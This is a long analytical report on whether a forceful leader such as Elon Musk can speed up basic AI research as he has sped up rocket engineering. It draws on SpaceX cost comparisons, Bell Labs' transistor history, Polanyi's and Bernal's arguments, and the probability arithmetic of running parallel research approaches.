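# Whether strong leadership can speed up basic AI research the way it speeds up engineering projects

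## What the question means

Research management is the study of how organisations choose, fund and direct research. One of its older questions is how far a single strong leader can speed up discoveries. The question has returned with artificial intelligence (AI) because some people who now lead AI companies made their names by building other things quickly. The obvious example is Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI in 2023. A leader's success in making rockets cheaper is not enough to show whether that leader can also speed up discoveries.

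The rocket record is fairly good. According to SpaceX's account in SpaceNews, the company took its Falcon 9 rocket from a blank sheet to a first launch in four years and seven months, for just over $300 million. NASA used a cost model to estimate that the same rocket would have cost $4.0 billion under the agency's traditional culture and $1.7 billion under a more commercial one (*Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates*, 2011). NASA staff then visited SpaceX and found that more of the hardware came off the shelf, or from the smaller Falcon 1, than the study had assumed. Scientific American's *NASA Figures Show That Commercial Rocket Costs Less Than Half as Much* gives the revised estimates as $1.4 billion and $443 million.

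Those figures measure money, and they reflect a whole way of working rather than Musk in particular. They also concern rockets, and engineers understood the physics of rockets and knew they could reach orbit long before SpaceX existed.

### Basic research and engineering programmes

In this report, basic research means work to find out what is true or possible when nobody knows which approach, if any, will succeed. An engineering project is work towards a specified product using principles already known to be sound, so a manager can list the parts of the work and schedule them.

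OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the handbook for measuring research and development in national statistics, instead defines basic research by its purpose: people do it to acquire new knowledge, "without any particular application or use in view". That definition would exclude much of the work in AI companies, since they hope to sell the results. But the manual also includes "oriented basic research", which people do expecting it to provide a broad base of knowledge for problems they already recognise. That is a fair description of much AI research. For a question about speed, though, the motive matters less than the uncertainty, because research is hard to speed up when nobody knows where to look.

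In *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, the economist Burton Klein (1962) contrasted building a bridge with developing a fighter aircraft. Klein worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and had about fifty case studies of military projects to draw on. Before engineers build a bridge, they study the site, the traffic and the stresses, and if the design is good they seldom have to change it much. They have to make the best use of known alternatives, whereas the developers of a new fighter must first find good alternatives, and they learn as they go.

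Of the six fighter projects he cited, four ended up with a different engine than planned, three ended up with different electronics, and five needed extensive changes to the airframe. Only one aircraft ended up with the parts and military role its planners had intended, and by then another fighter could do its job about as well.

Developing a fighter is not basic research, because the equations of aerodynamics were already known. So were the principles behind the airborne radars that Klein also examined. Yet in ten of twelve radar programmes, the developers spent several times as much after the first full-scale test as before it. Knowing the principles does not guarantee a predictable programme, so the definition of an engineering programme describes one end of a range. Klein's preliminary figures for 22 weapon systems support this, since early cost estimates scattered more widely for systems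 that required bigger technical advances.

Frederic Scherer of Harvard, in a comment printed with Klein's paper, thought that most of this uncertainty was man-made. He guessed that unforeseeable and unavoidable technical trouble caused less than 30 per cent of the overruns in time and cost that his group had studied. The rest came from estimates trimmed to sell a programme, changes of plan, missing funds and slow decisions. One fighter went through four engines, and lost its first choice because a higher-priority aircraft had a claim on the supply.

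Klein wanted much more evidence before he accepted this. He pointed out that the fighter with the largest initial funding, which its backers had pushed fastest, also needed the most extensive changes. Neither man had the data to settle the matter, but it is important because a strong leader can eliminate slow decisions and fight for the engine, but can do much less about delay that comes from not knowing what will work.

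Most real projects contain both kinds of work. The OECD manual says that the types of work are rarely clearly separated within an organisation, and that the same staff in one unit may do basic research, applied research and development. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, put research on unsettled physics and the construction of factories under one command. It is usually more accurate to describe part of a project as research than the whole project.

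### Four decisions

A directing leader is one person with the authority to decide which approaches an organisation pursues or drops. "Strong leadership" usually means more than that, so it helps to separate four decisions. This division is a working one for this question and does not come from the literature.

1. The goal: which problem or field the organisation works on.
2. The people and money: whom to hire, how much to spend and for how long.
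3. The number of approaches: whether to run one, or several in parallel.
4. The choice of approach: which one to back, and which to drop.

A leader's decisions require different kinds of knowledge. A leader can set a goal and a budget without any idea of how the problem will be solved. To decide how many approaches to run, a leader only needs to know roughly how uncertain the field is and what an early test costs. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, built a mathematical model of that decision for the Air Force. He concluded that parallel approaches look best when the advance sought is large, the best alternative is in real doubt, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

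Klein illustrated this with an example in which a complete development costs $100 million, but $15 or $20 million of early work is enough to show which designs are promising. A manager can then take five designs through the early stage for the price of finishing one. Klein compared the job to solving a crime, where the detective wants to eliminate suspects quickly and cheaply. If nobody learns anything until the whole $100 million is spent, the manager may as well pick the design with the best odds, but Klein thought such cases were rare. Klein and William Meckling had already argued in *Application of Operations Research to Development Decisions* (1958) that a developer should start with a wide range of alternatives and narrow it as the work proceeds.

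Backing one approach is harder to do from above. It takes a judgement about technical content, and the content changes with every result.

The invention of the transistor, described in Nelson's *The Link Between Science and Invention* (1962), shows how an organisation can be firm on the other decisions and leave this one to its researchers. In 1945 the managers of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, agreed to gather their solid-state physicists into one group. They gave it roughly half a million dollars a year, enough for twenty or thirty scientists, and let it follow several lines of work for about two years without pressing for a product. William Shockley, who headed the group jointly with a colleague, believed he could make an amplifier by applying an external electric field to a semiconductor. This did not work, and even when the effect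 had the right sign, it was about a thousandth of what his theory predicted.

Another member of the group, John Bardeen, proposed that the surface of the material was trapping the electrons. While he and Walter Brattain were testing ways around this, they noticed an unexpected kind of amplification, which led to the first transistor. Nelson found no sign that anyone had ever listed the possible approaches and picked the best, and nobody was considering the successful approach when the project began.

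Some direction came from above, or at least from Shockley, whose enthusiasm drew the group towards amplifiers. Nelson could not tell how much of Shockley's influence was authority and how much was persuasion. Bell's managers also kept some control over which goals researchers pursued. According to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, Karl Jansky opened a new field of investigation there in 1932 and was barred from pursuing it.

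### Sooner than when?

A leader sped up a discovery if the same people, with the same money, would have made it later without that leader. The date when they would have made it is almost never available.

An announced schedule is an unsuitable baseline for judging whether a leader sped up research because, as Scherer observed, sponsors write optimistic schedules to win approval. A rival organisation is a better baseline, but it will rarely have had the same staff and budget. Famous leaders attract both, so a simple comparison credits the leader's direction with work done by the extra scientists. Attracting those scientists is a real contribution, but it should be counted under people and money. If they would otherwise have worked on the same problem elsewhere, their move may have saved the world very little time.

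Leaders also tend to enter a field when it looks promising, which is when somebody else is likely to make the same discovery. Nelson reports that by the start of the Second World War many semiconductor researchers already thought the time ripe for major breakthroughs, and that a group at Purdue University was doing work during and after the war that might have led to the transistor. If Purdue would have invented it a year after Bell did, then Bell's arrangements brought the transistor to the world only one year sooner, however much they were worth to Bell. When many groups are searching at once, a leader can help one of them finish first without bringing the discovery forward by much, and histories of the winning group usually record only that it was first.

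Hindsight makes this worse, because once an approach has succeeded, the decision to back it looks obvious, and people forget the leaders who backed other approaches just as strongly.

NASA's Falcon 9 estimates are a rare attempt to calculate the missing comparison, and they show how hard it is even in a favourable case. An analyst can enter a rocket's engines, tanks and electronics into a model one by one, yet the commercial estimate still fell by about three-quarters once NASA staff had seen the hardware. A discovery has no list of parts to enter, so the available evidence is indirect, such as comparisons of rivals working at the same time or of organisations before and after a change of direction, and statistics on large numbers of research teams.

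### What counts as an advance in AI

An AI model of the current kind is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Training is the process of setting the weights. Engineers start with random values and feed in text whose continuation they already have. A program measures how far each guess misses the true continuation, works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the miss smaller, and moves each weight a little in the better direction. For one weight *w* the step is

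*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × (slope of the error with respect to *w*)

where *η* is a small number that fixes the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Further training usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and people or other programs score the results. All of it takes computing power, or compute for short, and the largest runs occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

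There are two broad ways to get a better model. One is to scale up, using a larger model and more data and compute with little change of method. The other is to change the method, for instance by connecting the network differently, training it to predict something else, or finding a new source of feedback. A research advance in AI is a change of method that works. Nobody knows whether a change works until it is tested, and the fair test is to train a model with each method, using the same data and compute, and see whether the new method does better or does something the old one could not do at all.

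A larger training run is mostly an engineering programme. A manager can schedule the work of buying chips, putting up buildings, securing electricity and keeping the machines running, so the rocket record is directly relevant. The OECD manual makes a similar distinction in its computing examples, classing research on the properties of general algorithms as basic research and a start-up's work to turn researchers' code into a product as experimental development.

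The line between basic research and engineering is also blurred in AI. When people first chose to scale up models, it was an open question whether scaling would keep producing improvements, so the decision to scale was once a choice of approach. And when a company announces a model with better scores, readers cannot tell from the scores alone whether they came from a new method or a bigger training run. Most claims about how fast an AI leader's laboratory is moving have the same ambiguity.

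### Three views

One view is that a strong leader speeds up research much as he speeds up rocket projects, by setting a hard goal, gathering talent and cutting delay. Musk acted in line with this view in July 2025 when, as NDTV reported, he abolished the title "researcher" at xAI and made everyone an engineer. The AI scientist Yann LeCun publicly criticised the change.

The opposing view is that basic research gains little from a single director, because no director can know which approach will work, and the researchers doing the work usually know more about how promising an approach is.

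Between them is the view that it depends on the problem, and on which of the four decisions the leader makes personally.

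## The case that a strong leader speeds up research too

Musk decided to abolish the title "researcher" after Aditya Gupta, who worked at xAI, posted on X that the company was looking for "researchers and engineers". Musk replied that the two titles were a "thinly-masked way of describing a two-tier engineering system" and added, "There are only engineers." He called "researcher" a relic of academia and, as NDTV quotes him, a "pretentious, low-accountability term". He claimed that SpaceX did more advanced research on rockets and satellites than all the world's university laboratories combined. Gupta changed his advertisement to ask for "solid engineers".

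Musk didn't say how to measure research, so nobody can check his comparison with universities. His complaint about accountability is more interesting, because a researcher can follow a poor idea for years and still publish papers about it, while a rocket either reaches orbit or fails. If this lack of accountability is the main reason research is slow, a leader who holds researchers to the same standard as engineers should get results sooner.

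Musk gave fuller reasons in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He said that most of the work at an AI company is engineering, "not coming up with a fundamentally new algorithm", and that engineering would make up so much of all future work that it "rounds up to 100%". He may well be right about the share of hours, but a new algorithm can take very few hours and still determine what the rest of the work achieves, so that share does not show whether a leader can speed up its discovery.

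LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to the 2025 announcement on LinkedIn. His main point was that a company that judges researchers and engineers by the same criteria runs "the risk of killing breakthrough innovation". He thought breakthroughs needed teams with a long horizon and few constraints from management, and he cited Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC as examples. The Hans India's *Meta's AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk's Plan to Merge Research*, which quotes the reply, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic also give all their technical staff the same job title. The job title probably matters much less than how staff are judged at the annual review. A researcher who spends a year showing that a promising approach fails has saved colleagues a lot of time, but has no product to show at that review.

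The two men had argued about this before. In May 2024 Musk advertised for people who believed in xAI's mission of "understanding the universe", and LeCun attacked him for spreading conspiracy theories. LeCun said he liked Musk's cars and rockets, but told him, "You don't seem to understand how research works." Musk asked what research LeCun had done in the past five years. When LeCun cited more than 80 technical papers since January 2022, Musk told him he was going soft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and Meta's AI maestro Yann LeCun almost come to blows* (2024).

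LeCun also wrote that "if you do research and don't publish, it's not science" (quoted in Mind Matters, *Musk and LeCun Have a Superficial Debate About Science*, 2024). This is too strict as a definition, because a secret discovery is still a discovery. It makes more sense as a claim about speed, since other people can build on a published result.

### How a leader shortens an engineering programme

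Musk has a procedure for this, which he explained in 2021 on the YouTube channel Everyday Astronaut. The order of the steps matters.

1. Question every requirement. Each one must carry the name of a person who can defend it, because nobody can argue with a department.
2. Delete parts and steps. Engineers who never have to put anything back have deleted too little.
3. Simplify whatever is left.
4. Make it go faster.
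5. Automate it.

Musk's example came from the production line for Tesla's Model 3, where he had followed the steps backwards. A robot that placed fibreglass mats on the battery packs was holding up production. Musk worked on improving and speeding up the robot, and only then asked what the mats were for. The battery safety team told him they reduced noise, and the noise team told him they were for fire safety. Tesla recorded the sound in a car with the mats and one without. Nobody could hear a difference, so the company got rid of the mats and the robot.

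Any engineer could have asked the same question. But each team believed that the other needed the mats, and neither could remove them alone. Musk had authority over both teams, so he could order the test and act on the result the same day.

The story is his own account, and this way of working has drawbacks. In a collection of readers' comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, an engineer who had worked for Tesla's American rivals described comparing dismantled Teslas with competing cars. The engineer found the structures up to the Model 3 inefficient and the variation in dimensions "shocking", and thought most other carmakers' procedures would have kept them from releasing such a car.

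Musk spends most of his time on what he calls the limiting factor, meaning the task that holds up everything else. Suppose an engine takes ten months to develop and a fuel tank takes six, and two teams work on them at the same time. Halving the time for the tank would not finish the rocket any sooner, but taking three months off the engine would bring the rocket forward by three months. A leader who can see every part of the programme can move people and money from the tank to the engine, and then look for the next bottleneck.

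Musk told Patel that he finds it by holding detailed engineering reviews every week, or twice a week for the most urgent work. The people who report to his managers speak for themselves, without preparation, so that the managers cannot make the news sound better than it is. He remembers what each person said the week before and asks himself, "are we converging to a solution or not?" By 2018 he had decided that the team developing Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, had no chance of succeeding as things stood, and he took what he called drastic action. He has no regular meetings with his tunnelling firm, The Boring Company, because he thinks it is going well enough.

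Quick decisions save more time than they seem to, because waits add up. One Astral Codex Ten commenter who had worked on Orion, NASA's crew capsule, wrote that fixes needing an hour of work took six to twelve months because nobody had planned for them. If five such fixes each depend on the one before, five hours of work takes at least two and a half years. Another commenter defended the slow method for equipment that has to work at the first attempt, such as the James Webb Space Telescope. That is a fair exception, since nobody could launch a few cheap telescopes first to find the faults.

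SpaceX can learn from destroyed rockets. Musk told Patel that two boosters for Starship, the company's largest rocket, had exploded on the test stand, and one had destroyed the whole test facility. Each explosion shows engineers a fault they might otherwise have spent months looking for in calculations. But someone has to accept the loss in advance, and a committee whose members will share the blame is likely to ask for more analysis instead.

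The best example of accepting a risk is SpaceX's switch from carbon fibre to steel for Starship. SpaceX first chose carbon fibre because it is light, but it cost about fifty times as much as steel, the engineers could not make even a small section of the barrel without wrinkles, and curing the full structure needed a pressurised oven larger than any in existence. Musk proposed stainless steel, against some resistance. A steel rocket looks about twice as heavy at room temperature, but at the temperature of liquid oxygen and methane the right grade of steel has a similar strength for its weight to carbon fibre. Steel also tolerates more heat, so the ship needs much less shielding. Musk now says that the steel version weighs less and that it was "dumb" not to start with it.

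The leader who ended the carbon-fibre plan had also let it begin. He deserves credit for dropping it without waiting for his engineers to agree. But he could look up the strength of steel at low temperatures, and he knew that the early Atlas rockets had used thin steel tanks. A researcher whose approach is failing usually can't look up how the alternatives would perform.

### What the SpaceX record supports

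SpaceX spent well below even the lower of NASA's two revised estimates for the Falcon 9, the one for a commercial programme. About half of the difference between that estimate and the one for a traditional programme comes from the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for unexpected problems, which NASA left out of the commercial figure. The rest comes from the analysts' assumptions. The most important was the absence of government oversight, followed by stable requirements and an efficient team.

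These settings fit Musk's account of how to save time and money, but the analysts assumed their effects rather than measuring them. NASA did not study in detail why SpaceX had spent so little. SpaceX attributed it to a small workforce, few layers of management and little subcontracting. It limited subcontracting because it estimated that each dollar spent outside the company ended up costing three to five dollars.

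Comparing SpaceX with the aerospace company Orbital, its rival in the same NASA programme, is a better test. The programme paid private companies to develop cargo transport to the International Space Station and required them to contribute their own money. Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* gives the spending on both systems that reached the station. In 2017 dollars, counting everyone's contributions, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket and Dragon capsule cost about $1.02 billion to develop, and Orbital's Antares rocket and Cygnus capsule cost about $1.19 billion.

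SpaceX was roughly 15 per cent cheaper than Orbital, a real advantage but far smaller than the cost gap between the Falcon 9 and a traditional NASA rocket. Orbital had the same kind of agreement with NASA but was not led by Musk. The agreement therefore probably accounts for much of the saving people credit to him, although NASA never estimated what Antares would have cost the traditional way. SpaceX's cost advantage grew once both systems were flying. By Zapata's figures to mid-2017, NASA paid about $89,000 per kilogram delivered by SpaceX and about $135,000 per kilogram delivered by Orbital.

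Reusable boosters are stronger evidence for the value of a bold leader, because competitors considered the same idea and turned it down. At a conference in Singapore in 2013, Richard Bowles of the European launch company Arianespace said that SpaceX was selling a dream and that reusability was part of it. Europe then rejected a partly reusable version of its next rocket. Stratechery's *Elon Dreams and Bitter Lessons* recounts a later explanation from Jan Wörner, a former head of the European Space Agency. He said that with ten flights a year, a reusable rocket would leave the factory building about one new launcher a year, and that no factory could run like that. SpaceX landed its first Falcon 9 booster in 2015.

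Wörner's arithmetic was correct for ten flights. Musk was planning for far more, and he could create some of the demand himself by building a satellite network. A committee at Arianespace could hardly have approved one for that purpose. SpaceX flew 25 times in 2020 and reached its hundredth launch of 2026 on 18 August, according to Space Daily's *On 18 August, SpaceX logged its 100th launch of 2026* (2026). In 2025 it made 165 orbital launches. *SpaceX launches its 50th mission of the year* (Wall, 2026) reports that 42 of the first 50 flights of 2026 carried SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, and that the booster on the fiftieth was making its fifteenth flight.

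Customers have benefited less than the launch rate suggests. Stratechery puts SpaceX's list price at $67 million for a launch that cost the company as little as $15 million. SpaceX could charge that much partly because it had no real competition. Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) describes an analysis in which NASA's payments to launch providers rose by about 4 per cent a year.

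Landing a booster was uncertain, but the engineers knew what success would look like, and they could tell from each crash how far off they were. Starship's heat shield is closer to research, because nobody has made one that can return from orbit and fly again without lengthy repairs. Musk told Patel that this was the biggest remaining problem and that the ship had lost a lot of tiles on its way down. Fortune (2026) reported that Starship was still in flight testing in May 2026. Musk has led both projects with the same urgency, but progress has been slower where the solution was less clear. This is only weak evidence that uncertainty was the cause, because Starship is also a much larger and more complicated rocket.

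### Which methods carry over to research

A strong leader's ability to attract talent carries over most easily from engineering to research, since a leader can hire people who might find the right approach without knowing what it is. Musk interviewed the first few thousand employees of SpaceX himself, according to Fortune. But a leader's reputation can drive people away. LeCun said in 2026 that Musk's treatment of his previous team had made it very hard for Musk to hire top people in AI, according to Gizmodo's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Calls xAI a 'Failure'*. LeCun is hardly a neutral judge, but his claim is plausible because good researchers can usually choose where to work.

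The ability to raise money carries over from engineering to research too, and it matters more in AI than in most sciences because every large experiment uses expensive compute. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, and a few months later was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) attributes this to investors' hopes for growth and their devotion to Musk. The Astral Codex Ten commenter who criticized Tesla thought Musk's genius lay in raising money, and that most engineers could have managed the technical side. A research director who could raise money like that could pay for many more experiments, including ones that looked unlikely to work.

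A leader can also make separate groups combine their work. An AI company may have dozens of groups with competing ideas about data, training and network design, but it can afford only a few very large training runs. Somebody has to decide which ideas go into the next one and get the groups to make their work fit together. Otherwise, the groups may argue for months or each build a separate system. Having a leader make these decisions saves time even when the leader has no ideas to contribute, although it can leave out a good idea that was not ready.

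Ending weak projects is harder. Every research organisation has some that continue out of habit or loyalty, and a director who stops them frees people for better work. But Musk decides whether to stop a project by judging whether the team is converging on a solution, which requires knowing roughly what the solution is. A weekly chart of Shockley's progress with his amplifier at Bell Labs would have looked terrible. It would have been sensible to drop his design at that point, but ending the whole project would have prevented the experiments that led to the transistor.

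Most of the remaining methods depend on a known target. Engineers can delete a part and test whether the rocket still works, but a researcher cannot tell which steps of an unfinished discovery are unnecessary. Finding the limiting factor also requires a list of the tasks. Deadlines have a similar problem. Musk told Patel that he aims for the earliest date that has a 50 per cent chance of success, and that work expands to fill the time he allows. He can roughly estimate that chance for a factory because other people have built factories. Even then his dates are often wrong, and thezvi argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that they mean nothing. LeCun's criticism was milder. VentureBeat reported that he said in 2024 that an ambitious vision was great but that predictions such as "1 million robotaxis by 2020" were counterproductive.

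Fast testing falls somewhere between the two groups. Researchers often need to try many things and learn from the failures, so a leader who gives them equipment without months of approvals will speed them up whatever they are looking for. In AI, they can train a small model with a new method and have a score within days. They can see from the score whether the method helped on that test, but they may not be able to tell whether it will still help in a model a thousand times larger.

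Musk's best argument about AI avoids most of these difficulties. He told Patel that the leading companies are rarely more than about six months apart in their ideas, because the ideas travel "back and forth with the people". If every company soon has the same methods, the one that installs chips and electricity fastest will lead, and Musk is good at building things fast. This is a plausible account of how a company could win, but somebody still has to come up with the ideas. A leader who follows this strategy speeds up research only indirectly, by giving researchers more compute.

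### Bernal's argument for planned science

The idea that direction could speed up science is much older than Musk's companies. Its best-known advocate was J. D. Bernal, a British Marxist and crystallographer who worked out the structure of molecules from the way crystals scatter X-rays. In *The Social Function of Science* (1939), he argued that Britain spent far too little on science and wasted much of what it did spend through poor organisation. Laboratories duplicated one another's work, scientists struggled to find the results they needed among thousands of journals, and private firms kept useful findings secret. Bernal thought a society that planned its research around human needs would make faster progress, and he saw the Soviet Union as a country trying to do this.

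Bernal knew that nobody can schedule a discovery. He wanted a plan that scientists would revise as results came in and that kept a place for fundamental research. His argument is strongest on the first two of the four decisions, setting the goal and assigning people and money. A neglected disease may stay uncured only because no one funds research on it, and a planner can fund that research without knowing what the cure will be.

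Bernal's views offer only limited support for a directing leader. He expected scientists to plan research together through their own institutions, and he would not have wanted a company's owner to do it for them. He also wanted results to circulate freely, which puts him closer to LeCun than to Musk on secrecy. The chemist Michael Polanyi replied that even scientists could not plan science centrally.

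### The founders nobody studies

People who admire forceful leaders usually base their view on the ones who succeeded. Suppose 100 forceful founders and 100 cautious ones start companies in a difficult field. Of the forceful founders, five succeed spectacularly and 95 go bankrupt. Of the cautious ones, one succeeds spectacularly, 50 build decent businesses and 49 fail. An author who writes about the six great successes will find that five had forceful founders, and may conclude that forcefulness works. But anyone who had backed a forceful founder at the start would have faced a 95 per cent chance of bankruptcy.

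The numbers in this example are invented, but the problem it illustrates is real. The first three launches of SpaceX's Falcon 1 failed. If the fourth had failed too, the company might well have run out of money, and there would be few books about its management. NASA's cargo programme also backed Rocketplane Kistler, which dropped out after receiving some early funding, and hardly anyone now asks how it was managed. Without a list of everyone who tried Musk's methods, nobody can say how often they fail.

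Society might still prefer the hundred forceful leaders if five great successes are worth more than everything else the two groups achieve. That would be a good reason to let many forceful leaders try different things, but not to put one of them in charge of a whole field.

Musk's defenders can point out that he has succeeded with both rockets and cars, which probably rules out pure luck. The successes were not independent, though, because each one brought money and admirers to the next. They were also both in engineering, so the second adds confidence about engineering but not much about research.

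Musk himself doubts that people who succeed at one company can easily repeat that success at another. He told Patel that rivals used to recruit Tesla's executives as if they carried "pixie dust", and that he had made the same mistake when he hired from Google and Apple. None of those hires brought instant success. He explained this by saying that "people are people", but they may also have owed part of their earlier success to the organisations they left.

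LeCun's examples have the same weakness as Musk's. Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC are famous because of what their researchers found, so a list of famous laboratories leaves out any that gave people as much freedom but discovered very little.

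## The case that basic research gains little from a single director

Polanyi made his fullest case against planned science in *The Republic of Science* (1962), which compares scientists to the citizens of a republic. He argued that scientists who choose their own problems are already cooperating closely, even if they may look disorganised, and that nobody at the top could organise them better.

Polanyi asked what would happen if the members of a group stopped hearing from one another. Women shelling peas would shell just as many in separate rooms, so their work involves no coordination. Scientists in separate rooms would carry on for a while with the problems they could already see, but they would soon run out of good ones, and science would stop. Scientists must therefore coordinate, and they do it by reading each other's results and changing their own plans in response. Polanyi called this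 coordination by mutual adjustment.

### The jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi's main illustration is a group of helpers hired to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as soon as possible. How quickly they finish depends heavily on how they work.

Helpers assembling a jigsaw puzzle gain from each other only when they all work on one puzzle that everyone can see. Each watches one stretch of the edge and a few loose pieces, and whenever someone fits a piece, the others look for the next one that can now go in. If they divide the pieces and work separately, hardly any of the pieces in one pile will fit together, and if each gets a complete copy of the puzzle, the team will finish little sooner than its best member would alone.

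If a supervisor takes over and decides every move, the helpers stop looking for openings and the team finds only the ones the supervisor spots. The team's performance falls, in Polanyi's words, to "that of the single person directing them from the centre". He believed central direction would limit scientists in the same way and bring their progress almost to a standstill.

On this view, basic research can only go forward one step at a time because nobody knows what the final result will look like. Each step goes best when the person who knows most about that part of the problem takes it. That person changes from one step to the next, so any fixed director will be the wrong person for most of the steps.

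This is a good argument against a leader who chooses the approach, but it is weaker against one who makes the other decisions. Few research directors choose every experiment. A supervisor who only hired another helper, or asked two of them to start on the puzzle's sky, would leave most of their initiative intact. Polanyi wanted funders to move money towards the growing points of science and away from exhausted fields. He did not mind whether the money came from one source or many, so long as funders followed scientific opinion about which people and subjects were promising.

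The puzzle also makes research look easier than it is. Anyone can try a piece for free and see whether it fits, whereas an AI researcher may need an expensive training run to test an idea. The pieces are also all in view, while AI companies keep many of their results secret. Polanyi's scientists adjust to each other through published work, so his argument applies better to a university than to a secretive company, and he explicitly excluded industrial and government laboratories from it. But researchers inside one company can usually see each other's work, and they can still adjust to it if their leader lets them.

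### How scattered judgements combine

Polanyi never really shows why thousands of separate judgements should produce a better result than a planner's judgement. He writes that the helpers working on his puzzle will do as well as possible if the most competent person decides each step, and then assumes that they meet this condition. Real scientists may instead all choose the easiest problems.

Polanyi thought that what he called "overlapping neighbourhoods" kept standards roughly equal from astronomy to medicine, although no single person could apply those standards everywhere. Each scientist can judge only a small part of science, but that part includes some work in neighbouring fields. A chemist can assess some biology, and a biologist can assess some medicine, so chains of such judgements connect distant fields.

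This explains how scientists come to agree, but not why they should be right, because a mistake can spread along the chain as easily as a sound judgement. In one of Polanyi's own examples, Lord Rayleigh published some simple experiments in 1947 which, if correct, would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none believed the results or thought them worth checking. Polanyi was satisfied that they had missed nothing, but they would probably have ignored Rayleigh even if he had been right. Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work, but thought this was justified by the need to keep out cranks.

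His defenders can answer part of the objection. A free system can succeed even if researchers' average judgement is poor, as long as one of them has the right idea and the freedom to try it, and colleagues can recognise a success when they see one. Those colleagues can wait for results before agreeing on an approach, whereas a director who picks a single approach has to be right in advance. This defence is strong when success is obvious, as it was with the transistor, but weaker when a result is ambiguous, because colleagues may overlook it.

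Polanyi also had some historical evidence. In 1945 the University Grants Committee, which advised on government funding for British universities, worried that the universities were following fashion and neglecting important subjects. It asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, to list the subjects that deserved more attention. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent the universities a circular that singled out seven proposals for new schools of research. The chemists had proposed a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester, where Polanyi was a professor of chemistry, mentioned this to him.

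He preferred the way Manchester had chosen its physics professors. The university had appointed the best physicist it could attract, whatever the field, and had hired Schuster, Rutherford, Bragg and Blackett in turn. Each worked in a branch of physics that was rare at the time.

The episode does not prove, as Polanyi thought, that a central authority could not improve on what scientists did spontaneously. The committee had no power to hire anybody and the universities ignored its list, so its failure is weak evidence about a leader who has a budget and can use it. Manchester is only one success, and Polanyi picked it himself. Stronger evidence for his view is that some of the country's best scientists could not produce a useful list of neglected subjects even when they tried.

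### The arithmetic of several approaches

Polanyi offered no numbers, but a simple formula captures part of his point. Suppose an organisation tries *n* approaches, each with the same chance *p* of working, and that the success or failure of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that a given approach fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one works is therefore

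1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If ten teams each try a different approach, and each approach independently has a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65 per cent. If a leader puts all ten teams on one approach, the chance is 10 per cent, unless the extra people make that approach more likely to work. They would have to raise its chance to about 65 per cent to match trying all ten.

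Scherer, the economist who commented on Klein's paper, later used this formula to study how organisations should schedule research. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) gives the example of ten approaches, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, which together have an 89 per cent chance that at least one will succeed.

The gains shrink as the number of approaches grows, because each new one matters only if all the others fail. With a 30 per cent chance each, the figures are:

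| Number of approaches | Chance that at least one works | Added by the last approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 points |
| 2 | 51% | 21 points |
| 3 | 66% | 15 points |
| 4 | 76% | 10 points |

Scherer's rule is to keep adding approaches until the next one costs more than it adds in expected value. Suppose a success is worth $100 million and each approach costs $12 million. The third approach is worth running because it adds nearly $15 million in expected value, but the fourth adds only about $10 million. If a success were worth $200 million, five approaches would be worth running.

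A leader with good judgement is still useful here, since the most promising approaches should be tried first. But the leader's opinion now affects only the order in which approaches are tried, so a mistake does much less harm than it would if everything depended on one choice.

The formula treats all successes as equally good, which is rarely true. In several samples of innovations that Scherer and a colleague studied, the most profitable tenth brought in between 48 and 93 per cent of all the profit. To see how this affects the best number of attempts, Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, simulated throwing darts at a board with 100 different payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous. If each throw cost $6,000, a player with perfect aim would throw 22 darts on average and hit only the squares worth more than that. A player throwing at random did best with 50 darts, and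 still came out about $150,000 ahead on average. Scherer warned that the results varied widely because they depended so much on whether a dart hit one of the huge payoffs. The comparison still suggests that perfect judgement would save many wasted throws, but that people without it can often compensate by throwing more.

### How long the search takes

A higher chance of success does not necessarily mean an earlier success. To see the effect on time, suppose exactly one of ten approaches is right, nobody knows which, and one team needs a year to test each of them.

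Suppose that one of ten approaches to a problem is right, and that one team needs a year to test each approach. If ten teams each take a different approach, they have the answer in one year. If a director instead merges the teams and has them try one approach at a time, they get in each other's way, so suppose they work only twice as fast as one team and spend half a year on each approach. If the director chooses the order at random, the right approach is equally likely to come anywhere from first to tenth. Its average position is 5.5, so the search takes 5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75 years on average, and five years if the right approach comes last.

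The director can do better by choosing a good order, but to beat one year, the right approach has to come earlier than second in the list on average. Suppose the director has a favourite and knows nothing about the other nine. When the favourite is wrong, the right approach comes sixth on average, and the search takes three years. The merged teams would therefore win only if the favourite were right more than 80 per cent of the time, and a director is unlikely to be that sure while much of the basic research remains to be done.

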